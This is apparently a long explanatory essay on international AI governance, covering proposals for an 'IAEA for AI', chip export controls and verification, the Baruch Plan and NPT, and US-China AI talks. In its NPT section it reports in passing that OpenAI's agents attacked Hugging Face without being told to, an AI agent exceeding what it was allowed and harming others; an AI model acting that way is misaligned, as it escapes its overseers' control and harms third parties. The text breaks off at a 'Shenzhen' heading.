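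Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang, proposes a stronger WAICO that would set binding safety standards, monitor compliance and run a facility for evaluating frontier models. States would sign a general treaty first and add stricter protocols as they came to agree on them. Few of the proposal's stricter elements appear in the agreement that states signed.

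For now, WAICO mainly offers benefits. China's foreign ministry says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Members that came to rely on Chinese models or data centres would have something to lose, but China, rather than WAICO, would control the supply. The IAEA ended up in a similar position when exporting governments kept control of reactor and fuel sales.

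### A "morally binding" promise in Washington

International bodies lack penalties partly because states are sovereign. The US government can bind American companies, because Congress can pass a law and courts can enforce it, but on 29 September 2026 it chose a voluntary agreement. President Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the agreement's four parts as layers.

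1. Each company adopts controls over the capabilities and behaviour of its models.
2. Its own staff monitor whether the controls are working.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them as well.
4. A committee of the company's board reviews what the internal and external auditors report.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He said he would name someone to oversee it and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

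*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. Critics answer that the companies are racing one another and will cut corners. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. Internal controls are weakest when managers are in a hurry. An outside auditor could help, but if only the company's directors see the findings, nobody else will know what to criticise.

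Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Compliance could therefore be high without the accord changing much. Companies still face penalties outside the accord. For example, OpenAI's critics have brought a class action under existing law over the Hugging Face hack.

#### How companies kept earlier promises

The accord resembles the voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, which nine more companies joined later. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised that the government would also pursue legislation. The 2026 text similarly suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Three years after the 2023 commitments, Duball describes Congress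 as still at an impasse.

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies on whether their public conduct matched the 2023 commitments. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need them to copy it.

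These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a zero may reflect secrecy rather than negligence. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing is careful or careless, so a promise of this kind is almost useless as a basis for criticism.

Companies did somewhat better at keeping a promise that was easy to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several large developers met the deadline, some only in the last days, while others missed it. As with anti-trafficking laws, publishing a document is easier than changing practice.

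### Is the UN too weak, or is it doing a different job?

Chatham House calls the UN's new AI bodies "mostly powerless", but also thinks they could produce powerful but non-binding norms. People who work with the UN are similarly divided. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped get both bodies created, told Stokel-Walker that recent events were unlikely to make any material difference at the UN in the short run. Nighat Dad, a former member of the Panel, said that "the brakes" belong to a few AI companies and their home governments.

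Supporters of a UN role in AI point to tasks that do not require the power to slow or stop its development. Friederike Schüür, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, thinks countries should regulate AI at home where they can and leave cross-border problems to the UN. She suggests sharing information about AI incidents so that each country need not build its own detection system. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union, argues that technical standards can turn general promises about safety into practical requirements.

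Sharing incident reports looks like the coordination that UN agencies do well, because every government gains from learning about a new kind of attack. The company that has to report the attack has less reason to share, because it may face lawsuits and lose customers. The UN could collect and compare reports, but it would probably need national laws to make companies file them.

Norms are harder to judge so early. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at roughly a third of all states, which would be about 64. An AI norm could pass that point without being adopted by the few countries where companies train frontier models. Wide support would still give campaigners and sympathetic officials in those countries something to cite.

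The UN can act faster with the powers it has than it could gain stronger ones, which governments would have to agree on first. The Panel reacted to the Hugging Face hack within months, and any member can propose a new resolution without waiting for the review. Oweke thinks any role beyond hosting blunt discussions depends on persuading the United States and its allies to trust the UN, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

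## What could an AI body withhold from a state that broke its rules?

An international AI body would probably own very little that states need. Companies make the chips and train the models, and governments decide whom those companies may supply. The body could inspect and judge, but its members would have to withhold the chips and models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that any "IAEA for AI" would share the IAEA's main limit, because it would depend on states' consent and could not enforce its rules alone.

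The body's members could withhold five things. Nobody has withheld all five from a state at once, so the times in the table are rough judgements.

| Lever | Who controls it now | How soon a cut would hurt | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and chipmaking machines | A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and their governments | Months to years | Smuggling, home-made chips, renting chips abroad |
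| Cloud computing | Mostly large American companies | Days | Front companies, providers outside the scheme |
| Access to frontier models | The companies that train them | Hours | Resellers, theft, models that anyone can download |
| Markets for AI products | Importing governments | Months | Hiding where the AI came from, selling elsewhere |
| Shared benefits | Nobody yet | Days for a service, never for a gift | Keeping what it has already received, finding another donor |

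### Slow levers and fast ones

Chips are the hardest of these to replace. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, reports that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and that ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item under nuclear export controls. Many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers.

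An AI body could certify states that follow its rules, and exporting governments would then license chip sales only to certified states. But refusing a license stops only new deliveries, and the chips a state already has keep working. Belfield argues that stockpiling does not help for long, because each generation of chips is out of date within years or even months. That is true for a state that wants to train frontier models, but one that only wants to run existing models can manage with old chips for much longer.

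Engineers might be able to make a cutoff take effect faster. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless their digital permission is regularly renewed. Chips already in use were not built this way, and someone would have to control the permissions.

A cloud company can close an account in an afternoon, and a model developer can block a country's users. Either step would quickly disrupt businesses that depend on the service, but the customer can come back under another name. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) therefore recommends that cloud companies identify their customers, as banks must. This would not help with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot take back a copy once it is on a computer in another country.

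A state that broke the rules could also lose access to foreign markets. Aviation has used this penalty for years. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's safety oversight falls below international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States. The European Union can already restrict an AI model's access to its market, and has been able to fine providers since August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). But software is harder to stop at a border than an aeroplane, particularly when it is part of another product.

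Shared benefits do not exist yet on any scale. O'Keefe suggests offering cheap access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. A state could accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. The body would keep more leverage by lending capacity in a data centre elsewhere, although the recipient would have good reason to prefer the chips.

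### What the proposals would take away

The main proposals combine these levers differently. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), would create an International AI Organization that certifies whole jurisdictions. The most drastic proposal is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

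| Proposal | What the body checks | What a rule-breaker could lose | Core members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | How well each state regulates its AI companies | Sales of AI products to members, and possibly chips | Any group of willing states |
| Belfield | Developers and data centres | New advanced chips | The United States and its allies, probably without China |
| O'Keefe | How well each state regulates its AI companies | Membership, and with it chips and AI software | The United States and its democratic allies |
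| Scholefield and colleagues | Large models and their developers | Permission to continue training a model | Must include the United States and China |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training runs and some research | Chips, trade and visas | The United States and China |

Governments seldom want to punish one another. Trager and colleagues have the best answer to this problem, which is to let a state keep its own certificate only if its laws restrict AI trade with uncertified states. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government would need to make a political effort to avoid it. They admit that this stronger version would be harder to start. It could also collapse if one or two large markets left, because others might then drop the requirement.

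Under their scheme, national regulators would license the largest models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Regulators would inspect their own countries' companies, and the international body would judge the regulators. This is meant to reassure governments that fear foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But as O'Keefe points out, a government may be lenient with a company it regards as a national champion. Smaller states could ask the international body to monitor companies for them, which would be cheaper than building a regulator.

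Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies less on trade. Government AI institutes would test any model above a set size during training, and if they found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the work. The treaty leaves that pause to the state itself, and the proposal suggests trade and shared benefits as reasons for states to join. Britain's institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a government could dispute almost any finding short of an obvious danger.

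The MIRI draft measures training in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Several models released by 2025 had already passed the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members could keep running existing AI models, which gives states a reason to join.

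MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft says that members need not act against states outside the agreement, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against them. A version linked to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes beyond withholding. Its *Article XII* cites the UN Charter's right of self-defence and argues that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against a dangerous AI project. The Iranian case suggests that the threat of attack could make a state less willing to report honestly.

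### What inspectors could check

A state should lose its chips only if someone can show that it broke the rules. Nuclear inspectors check that a state's declaration is correct and complete, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the same two checks. For AI, checking that a declaration is correct would mean counting the chips at a declared data centre and finding out what they have been used for. Checking that it is complete would mean looking for data centres the state did not declare.

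Krawec matched 24 of the IAEA's tools to possible AI versions and discussed three in detail.

- **A database of public information** is highly feasible. It would collect company announcements, research papers, patents and shipping records, and researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reports** have medium feasibility. Developers already publish some test results, and could add accidents and summaries of their computing use.
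- **A full hardware inventory** has low feasibility for now. Data centres would give a central authority a confidential list of their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment, but no authority exists that could demand one.

Unfortunately, the inventory would provide the best support for a penalty. A public database can raise suspicion, but a government will want better evidence before it stops billions of dollars in exports.

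Chips are in some ways easier to count than plutonium, because each can carry its own serial number and none gets stuck in pipes during processing, as plutonium can. Belfield thinks a useful register could start with reports from only six companies. Inspectors could also watch the few factories that make advanced chips, much as they watched missile plants under a 1987 treaty. American inspectors checked every truck that left a Soviet plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026).

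#### How many missing chips would matter?

The IAEA works with a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, and an AI body would need an equivalent for chips. A simple formula gives one:

**chips needed = training threshold ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds available)**

Suppose a state wants to finish a secret training run in 90 days, using chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100.

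| Training threshold | Where it comes from | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval limit in the MIRI draft | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in the MIRI draft, and Trager and colleagues' example for licensing | About 260 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | The usual threshold for extra scrutiny when Belfield wrote | About 26,000 |

Inspectors could hardly miss 26,000 chips, which need a large building and a lot of electricity, but they could easily miss 260. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips makes sense for its ban, because 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the same chips would pass the lower limit in about two weeks, so inspectors would depend on informers and intelligence to catch smaller runs.

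Finding hidden data centres requires less cooperation than other verification tasks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its approval or special rules for hardware. Satellites can detect large buildings and the heat they give off, and customs and bank records can reveal chip purchases. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks workable methods exist for some agreements, but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

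Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or seal. Belfield answers that this is true of a finished model but not of the training run, which needs expensive equipment and huge amounts of power. His reply is sound for training, but it helps much less afterward, when a thief can copy the weights.

A harder problem is that a state might break the rules faster than a penalty can take effect. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage warns that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours, minutes or even seconds, although others may take months. He hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could watch for the fast ones, but says nobody yet knows whether this would work. The threat of a penalty that takes a year to hurt can still deter a fast change, but the penalty can't stop one that is already under way.

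### From a suspected breach to restored access

Under Belfield's scheme, an International AI Agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to states that fail to meet those standards. The following example shows how a case might run for an invented country with 50,000 registered chips.

1. **Suspicion.** Auditors visit a data centre and find that 4,000 registered chips are missing. The Agency sends each missing chip a coded challenge and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. None of the missing chips does.
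2. **Explanation.** The register names the last company responsible for the chips. The government says that they broke and went for scrap. The Agency asks for the scrap, and for access to other sites.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors check randomly chosen racks for tampering. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the missing chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than six days to reach 10²⁴. The urgency therefore depends on which threshold the members chose.
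4. **Finding.** The government blocks a visit, and the Agency reports that it no longer meets the standards.
5. **Cut.** Members stop exporting advanced chips to the country. The 46,000 chips still in place go on working unless they have a remote switch.
6. **Restoration.** The government hands over 3,700 chips, accounts for the rest and accepts closer monitoring. Members reassess the country and allow exports again.

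Belfield allows for the last step, saying the cut "does not have to be permanent". He does not say who would vote on the finding or how long members could delay, and outcomes at the IAEA have often depended on those details. Under a proposal in War on the Rocks, the parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. This would leave less room for bargaining over each case, although a government determined to protect an ally could still dispute the facts.

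Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the same country would lose its certificate, and members would stop importing its AI products. This would hurt exporters that had nothing to do with the missing chips, giving them a reason to press the government to settle. Members that kept trading with the country would risk losing their own certificates.

### Does the chip lever still work?

Most of these proposals date from before 2026, and the evidence about chips has changed since then. American export controls are the closest existing test of withholding chips, though one government runs them for its own purposes.

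Chinese AI companies had been avoiding US chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule is only weeks old, but if this forecast is right, withholding computing power would slow a strong developer without stopping it.

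A state denied chips could also smuggle them in. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers with the company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). His testimony doesn't show how many get through, but it strengthens the case for a chip register.

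To the wider objection that controls encourage smuggling and home-made chips, Belfield replies that existing export controls already do so. O'Keefe concedes that his scheme would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and didn't join. *Article VII* from If Anyone Builds It describes building the capacity to make chips as slow and conspicuous, which gives a body time to respond to a newcomer, but this is less reassuring about a country that started years ago.

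Chinese open-weight models weaken two other levers. A state that loses access to American models can download a Chinese one instead. And if China stayed outside Trager and colleagues' scheme, a ban on products containing uncertified AI would also affect American companies, which would lobby against it. Companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor already use Chinese models, and removing them later would take years, according to a congressional report described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

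#### The falling cost of a given capability

The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This matters a great deal for a body that withholds computing power. If the whole fall came from models needing less computation, a state that kept a share *s* of its computing power could run its old level of capability again after this many years:

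**t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln 13**

| Computing power lost | Time to recover the old capability |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 3 months |
| 90% | About 11 months |
| 99% | About 22 months |

The real times would be longer, because some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips and lower prices, which the state might not get. The state would also need the newer, more efficient models, though it could download many of them. Epoch's figure measures the cost of using AI, so it is little help in estimating how quickly the state could train its own frontier model.

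Withholding chips can keep a state behind the frontier for as long as the frontier keeps moving, but it cannot long prevent the state from gaining a particular dangerous ability, such as help with making a biological weapon. Belfield acknowledged that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly. Scher and colleagues would let members change the thresholds and would restrict research that makes training more efficient. Lower thresholds would mean more data centres to inspect. Research can happen on a whiteboard, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor it.

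### Would it entrench the states that already have the technology?

Countries without a chip industry have reason to object, because the states that can withhold chips are largely the ones that already lead in AI, and those states would help write the rules that others must follow to buy chips. Belfield accepts that critics could compare his agreement to the NPT, which they accuse of dividing states into those allowed a dangerous technology and those denied it. He expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the agreement.

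He replies that the export controls exist anyway, and that his agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. This shows that the scheme could be fairer than controls run by one government, but not why the suppliers should decide what counts as good behaviour.

O'Keefe's answer is better because he would offer countries something in return for their consent. States that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, and the countries expected to receive them would help design the agreement from the start. He admits that some developing countries think the IAEA's similar promises fell short. Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for whichever states were most advanced in AI at the time, while keeping a voice for the others. A country that caught up would gain influence, but the scheme's export controls could make catching up harder. Scher and colleagues defend the opposite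 choice, an agreement that would start with a council of only the United States and China. They think this reflects where power lies and would let the agreement change quickly.

*Who watches the watchers*, an essay on the history of arms control, offers two tests of a regime: whether it rests on consent or coercion, and whether a state can refuse or leave "without losing everything". Making exit easier weakens a body's leverage, since a state that loses nothing by leaving has little reason to stay, but the body can choose how much to withhold. Refusing to supply new chips for frontier training would leave a country's hospitals and businesses running on the chips they have. A remote switch that stopped every chip would stop those chips too, and a government that knew about the switch would have a strong reason to buy elsewhere.

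The essay also finds that agreements with many members allowed more consultation but had weaker powers of inspection. If that pattern holds for AI, giving the excluded countries a real say could make breaches harder to prove. The suppliers might accept this in exchange for wider membership, because each additional member would mean one fewer place for a state cut off from chips to buy them.

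## Could such a body bind the United States and China?

Such a body probably could not bind the United States or China against their will. In most designs, the United States would supply much of the body's leverage. A body that relies on American companies to cut off rule-breakers would have little to use against the United States. China depends more on foreign suppliers, but American export controls already deny it the best chips, so the body would have less left to threaten it with. Yet companies in these two countries train nearly all frontier models, so rules that did not bind the two countries would miss most of the danger.

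The IAEA avoids this problem because its inspectors have no general right to check the countries with the most nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed a body with that right and the power to punish.

### The Baruch Plan

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials expected other countries to learn how to make them. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed an international authority to control the dangerous steps. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits the report mainly to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

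Bernard Baruch's speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with far more power than the IAEA has.

- It would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and control supplies of uranium and thorium.
- It would license and inspect less dangerous work, such as research reactors.
- Only its own scientists could do research on atomic explosives, so that they would know enough to recognise misuse.
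- It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world instead of keeping them in one place.

Giving the Authority sole ownership of enrichment plants would have made inspection simpler. When countries may lawfully run their own plants, inspectors have to work out what each plant is for, but under sole ownership any plant the Authority didn't run would be "an unambiguous danger signal".

Baruch wanted governments to agree in advance on penalties for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. No country would be able to veto the penalties. He thought a long debate would take up too much of the warning time, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He left the choice of penalties to later negotiation, and it is hard to see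 what would have worked against a great power short of war.

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its knowledge only once the system of control was working. The offer also depended on American "constitutional processes", so the Senate could have refused it.

#### The Soviet answer

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, and only then discuss how to check on one another. He also refused to give up the veto. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, he later said that his government could not accept Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

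Each side wanted the other to give up its main advantage first, which was the bomb for the Americans and secrecy for the Soviets. The early stages of Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States kept its weapons. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States in return for a promise that nobody could yet check.

Each government also wanted to look like the one that was serious about peace. In a telegram from Moscow, the US ambassador, Smith (1946), called Gromyko's offer "thoroughly disingenuous", insisted that the basic issue was inspection, and suggested ways to recapture the "moral ascendancy". An account held by the National Library of New Zealand records critics' reasonable complaint that the American plan "postponed everything essential", because it would abolish the bomb only after a long list of conditions had been met.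 The United States also exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the Commission was still negotiating.

On 30 December the Commission approved a version of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and governments never carried it out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

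A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin was already building a bomb. But the American design made it easy for him to justify refusing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that AI researchers mostly treat the plan as a warning. One, Boudreaux, argues that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An AI agreement that inspected Chinese data centres first and addressed American companies' advantages only later would have the same defect.

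### The exemption for five nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 avoided the problem by exempting the strongest states from its main rule. Article IX counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which five countries had done, most recently China in 1964. These five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards. All five have since invited the IAEA to inspect some civilian sites, but they choose the sites and can withdraw them.

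The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War, because both benefited if other countries did not get nuclear weapons. The other countries also had reasons to accept it, since they wanted inspectors in their neighbours' nuclear plants and many already had American or Soviet protection. But France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

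The exemption helped limit how many countries had the bomb, but it did little to restrain the five. The world's stock of warheads grew from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. Later cuts came mostly from agreements between the two largest powers.

The United States and China could copy this bargain by agreeing to keep the most dangerous AI out of everyone else's hands. Both want to stop terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon, although Chinese companies would have to stop releasing the weights of any model that could provide such help. But an exemption would leave the two countries free to build whatever they liked. That gap is worse for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

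### Reciprocity

American and Soviet leaders eventually limited their arsenals without any authority above them. Each side kept to the limits because the other could respond to cheating by building more weapons. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. They exchanged data, watched each other with satellites, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

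None of the main treaties is still in force. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but Russia did not resume participation. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

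Reciprocity needs two sides of roughly equal strength. When Baruch presented his plan in 1946, only the United States had nuclear weapons to give up. The first limits on missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. By 2002 the United States was much stronger than Russia. When it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that year, Russia's main response was to abandon START II, an arms treaty that had never taken effect.

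The United States has little reason to accept equal limits on AI as long as it thinks it is ahead of China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips.

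Each side also needs time to respond if the other cheats. Suppose both agree not to train models above a certain size and one breaks the agreement. If the other takes three months to find out and six more to train its own model, the cheater gets a nine-month lead. A nine-month lead in building missiles changed little in the Cold War, because each side could still destroy the other. Nobody knows whether a nine-month lead in AI would be decisive. A government that believes it would be has a strong reason to cheat, and an equally strong reason to suspect its rival. Better inspection shortens the time it takes to detect cheating, but to shorten the training time, each side would need to keep enough computing power in reserve to catch up quickly.

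A deal between two countries can also fail because a third country isn't bound by it. American officials complained that the 1987 INF Treaty left China free to build the missiles that the treaty banned. Limits on AI would be similarly hard to maintain if a company in another country developed frontier AI, though the chips it would need are hard to hide.

### Independent inspectors, national penalties

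Under *delegation*, both powers would let an international body inspect them but would impose any penalties themselves. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* describes a campaign's proposal for a similar arrangement. Governments would sign a binding treaty, write it into their own laws, and have national regulators impose the penalties. An international technical body, perhaps modelled on the IAEA, would carry out the same checks in every country. The campaign wanted an agreement in 2026, but governments have not reached one.

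The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that rivals can accept such inspectors. The United States and Russia had declared most of the world's chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors verified their destruction, which Russia completed in 2017 and the United States in 2023. But in 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. Neither army had much further use for the weapons, either, so giving them up was a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down in AI would be.

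Independent inspectors would have a clear advantage over reciprocity, because a finding by inspectors from neither country would be harder to dismiss than a rival's accusation. If American intelligence agencies accused China of conducting a secret training run, few people in Beijing would believe them, and other governments might not either. An independent finding would also protect a state from false accusations if it had kept its promise.

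However, the inspectors could not make anyone act on a finding. In 2018 the OPCW confirmed that a nerve agent had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Britain and its allies blamed Russia and expelled Russian diplomats. Russia denied responsibility, and the OPCW imposed no penalty. Russia had vetoed Security Council sanctions to protect Syria, and it would very likely have blocked any against itself.

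National courts could partly solve the problem of enforcing an AI treaty, because the rule-breaker might be a company. If Congress passed the necessary law, an American judge could fine a developer based on an inspector's report even if the White House objected. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a Chinese developer would face a penalty only if the party's leaders wanted one. American officials would probably complain that the treaty bound their companies more tightly than Chinese ones. Chinese officials could make the opposite complaint if Congress never passed the law.

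### A coalition of other countries

Other states could try to restrain a leading power without its agreement. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control important steps in making chips, and the European Union has a market that American companies would not want to lose. Together they could refuse to supply or buy from companies that rejected independent inspection.

The United States responds to pressure on its supply chains. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two countries later agreed to a trade truce, which they extended by two months in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House was still trying to get rare earth shipments back to appropriate levels. But China controlled the supply alone and was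 defending its own exports, while a coalition would have to keep several governments united behind a common rule.

Most of the governments with leverage over American companies also depend on the United States for defence. Taiwan is the clearest case, since it could hardly threaten the country whose help it expects against a Chinese invasion. American tariff threats were enough to delay a vote on shipping emissions in 2025, and the United States would probably fight much harder over AI.

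Against China, the coalition would repeat what export controls already do. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that further curbs will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Bessent's account partly supports this, since he said China had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own. China is also offering other countries partnerships and free models, which makes them less likely to join a coalition against it.

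Market pressure works better on companies than on governments. A developer that wants European customers may accept European inspectors, but a sales ban would not affect a model that the company uses only internally or supplies to its own country's military. The EU could therefore make commercial AI safer without settling how the United States and China restrain each other.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

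American and Chinese officials have been talking about AI, with long gaps, since 2024.

| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | First official talks on AI, with no agreement |
| November 2024 | Lima | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to begin a new dialogue |
| September 2026 | Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
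| November 2026 | Shenzhen | An understanding on military AI, according to Bessent |

The Geneva talks went badly partly because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official dialogue. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

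The talks resumed in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the same time, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The visit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*.

The two governments published matching statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither passage defines an incident or specifies when a government must report one. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) separately says that the two militaries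 will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

A channel between the two governments can still be useful. If an AI agent built in one country attacked a power grid in the other, a quick call might persuade the other government that it was an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on each side can test models, set thresholds and follow through.

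#### Shenzhen

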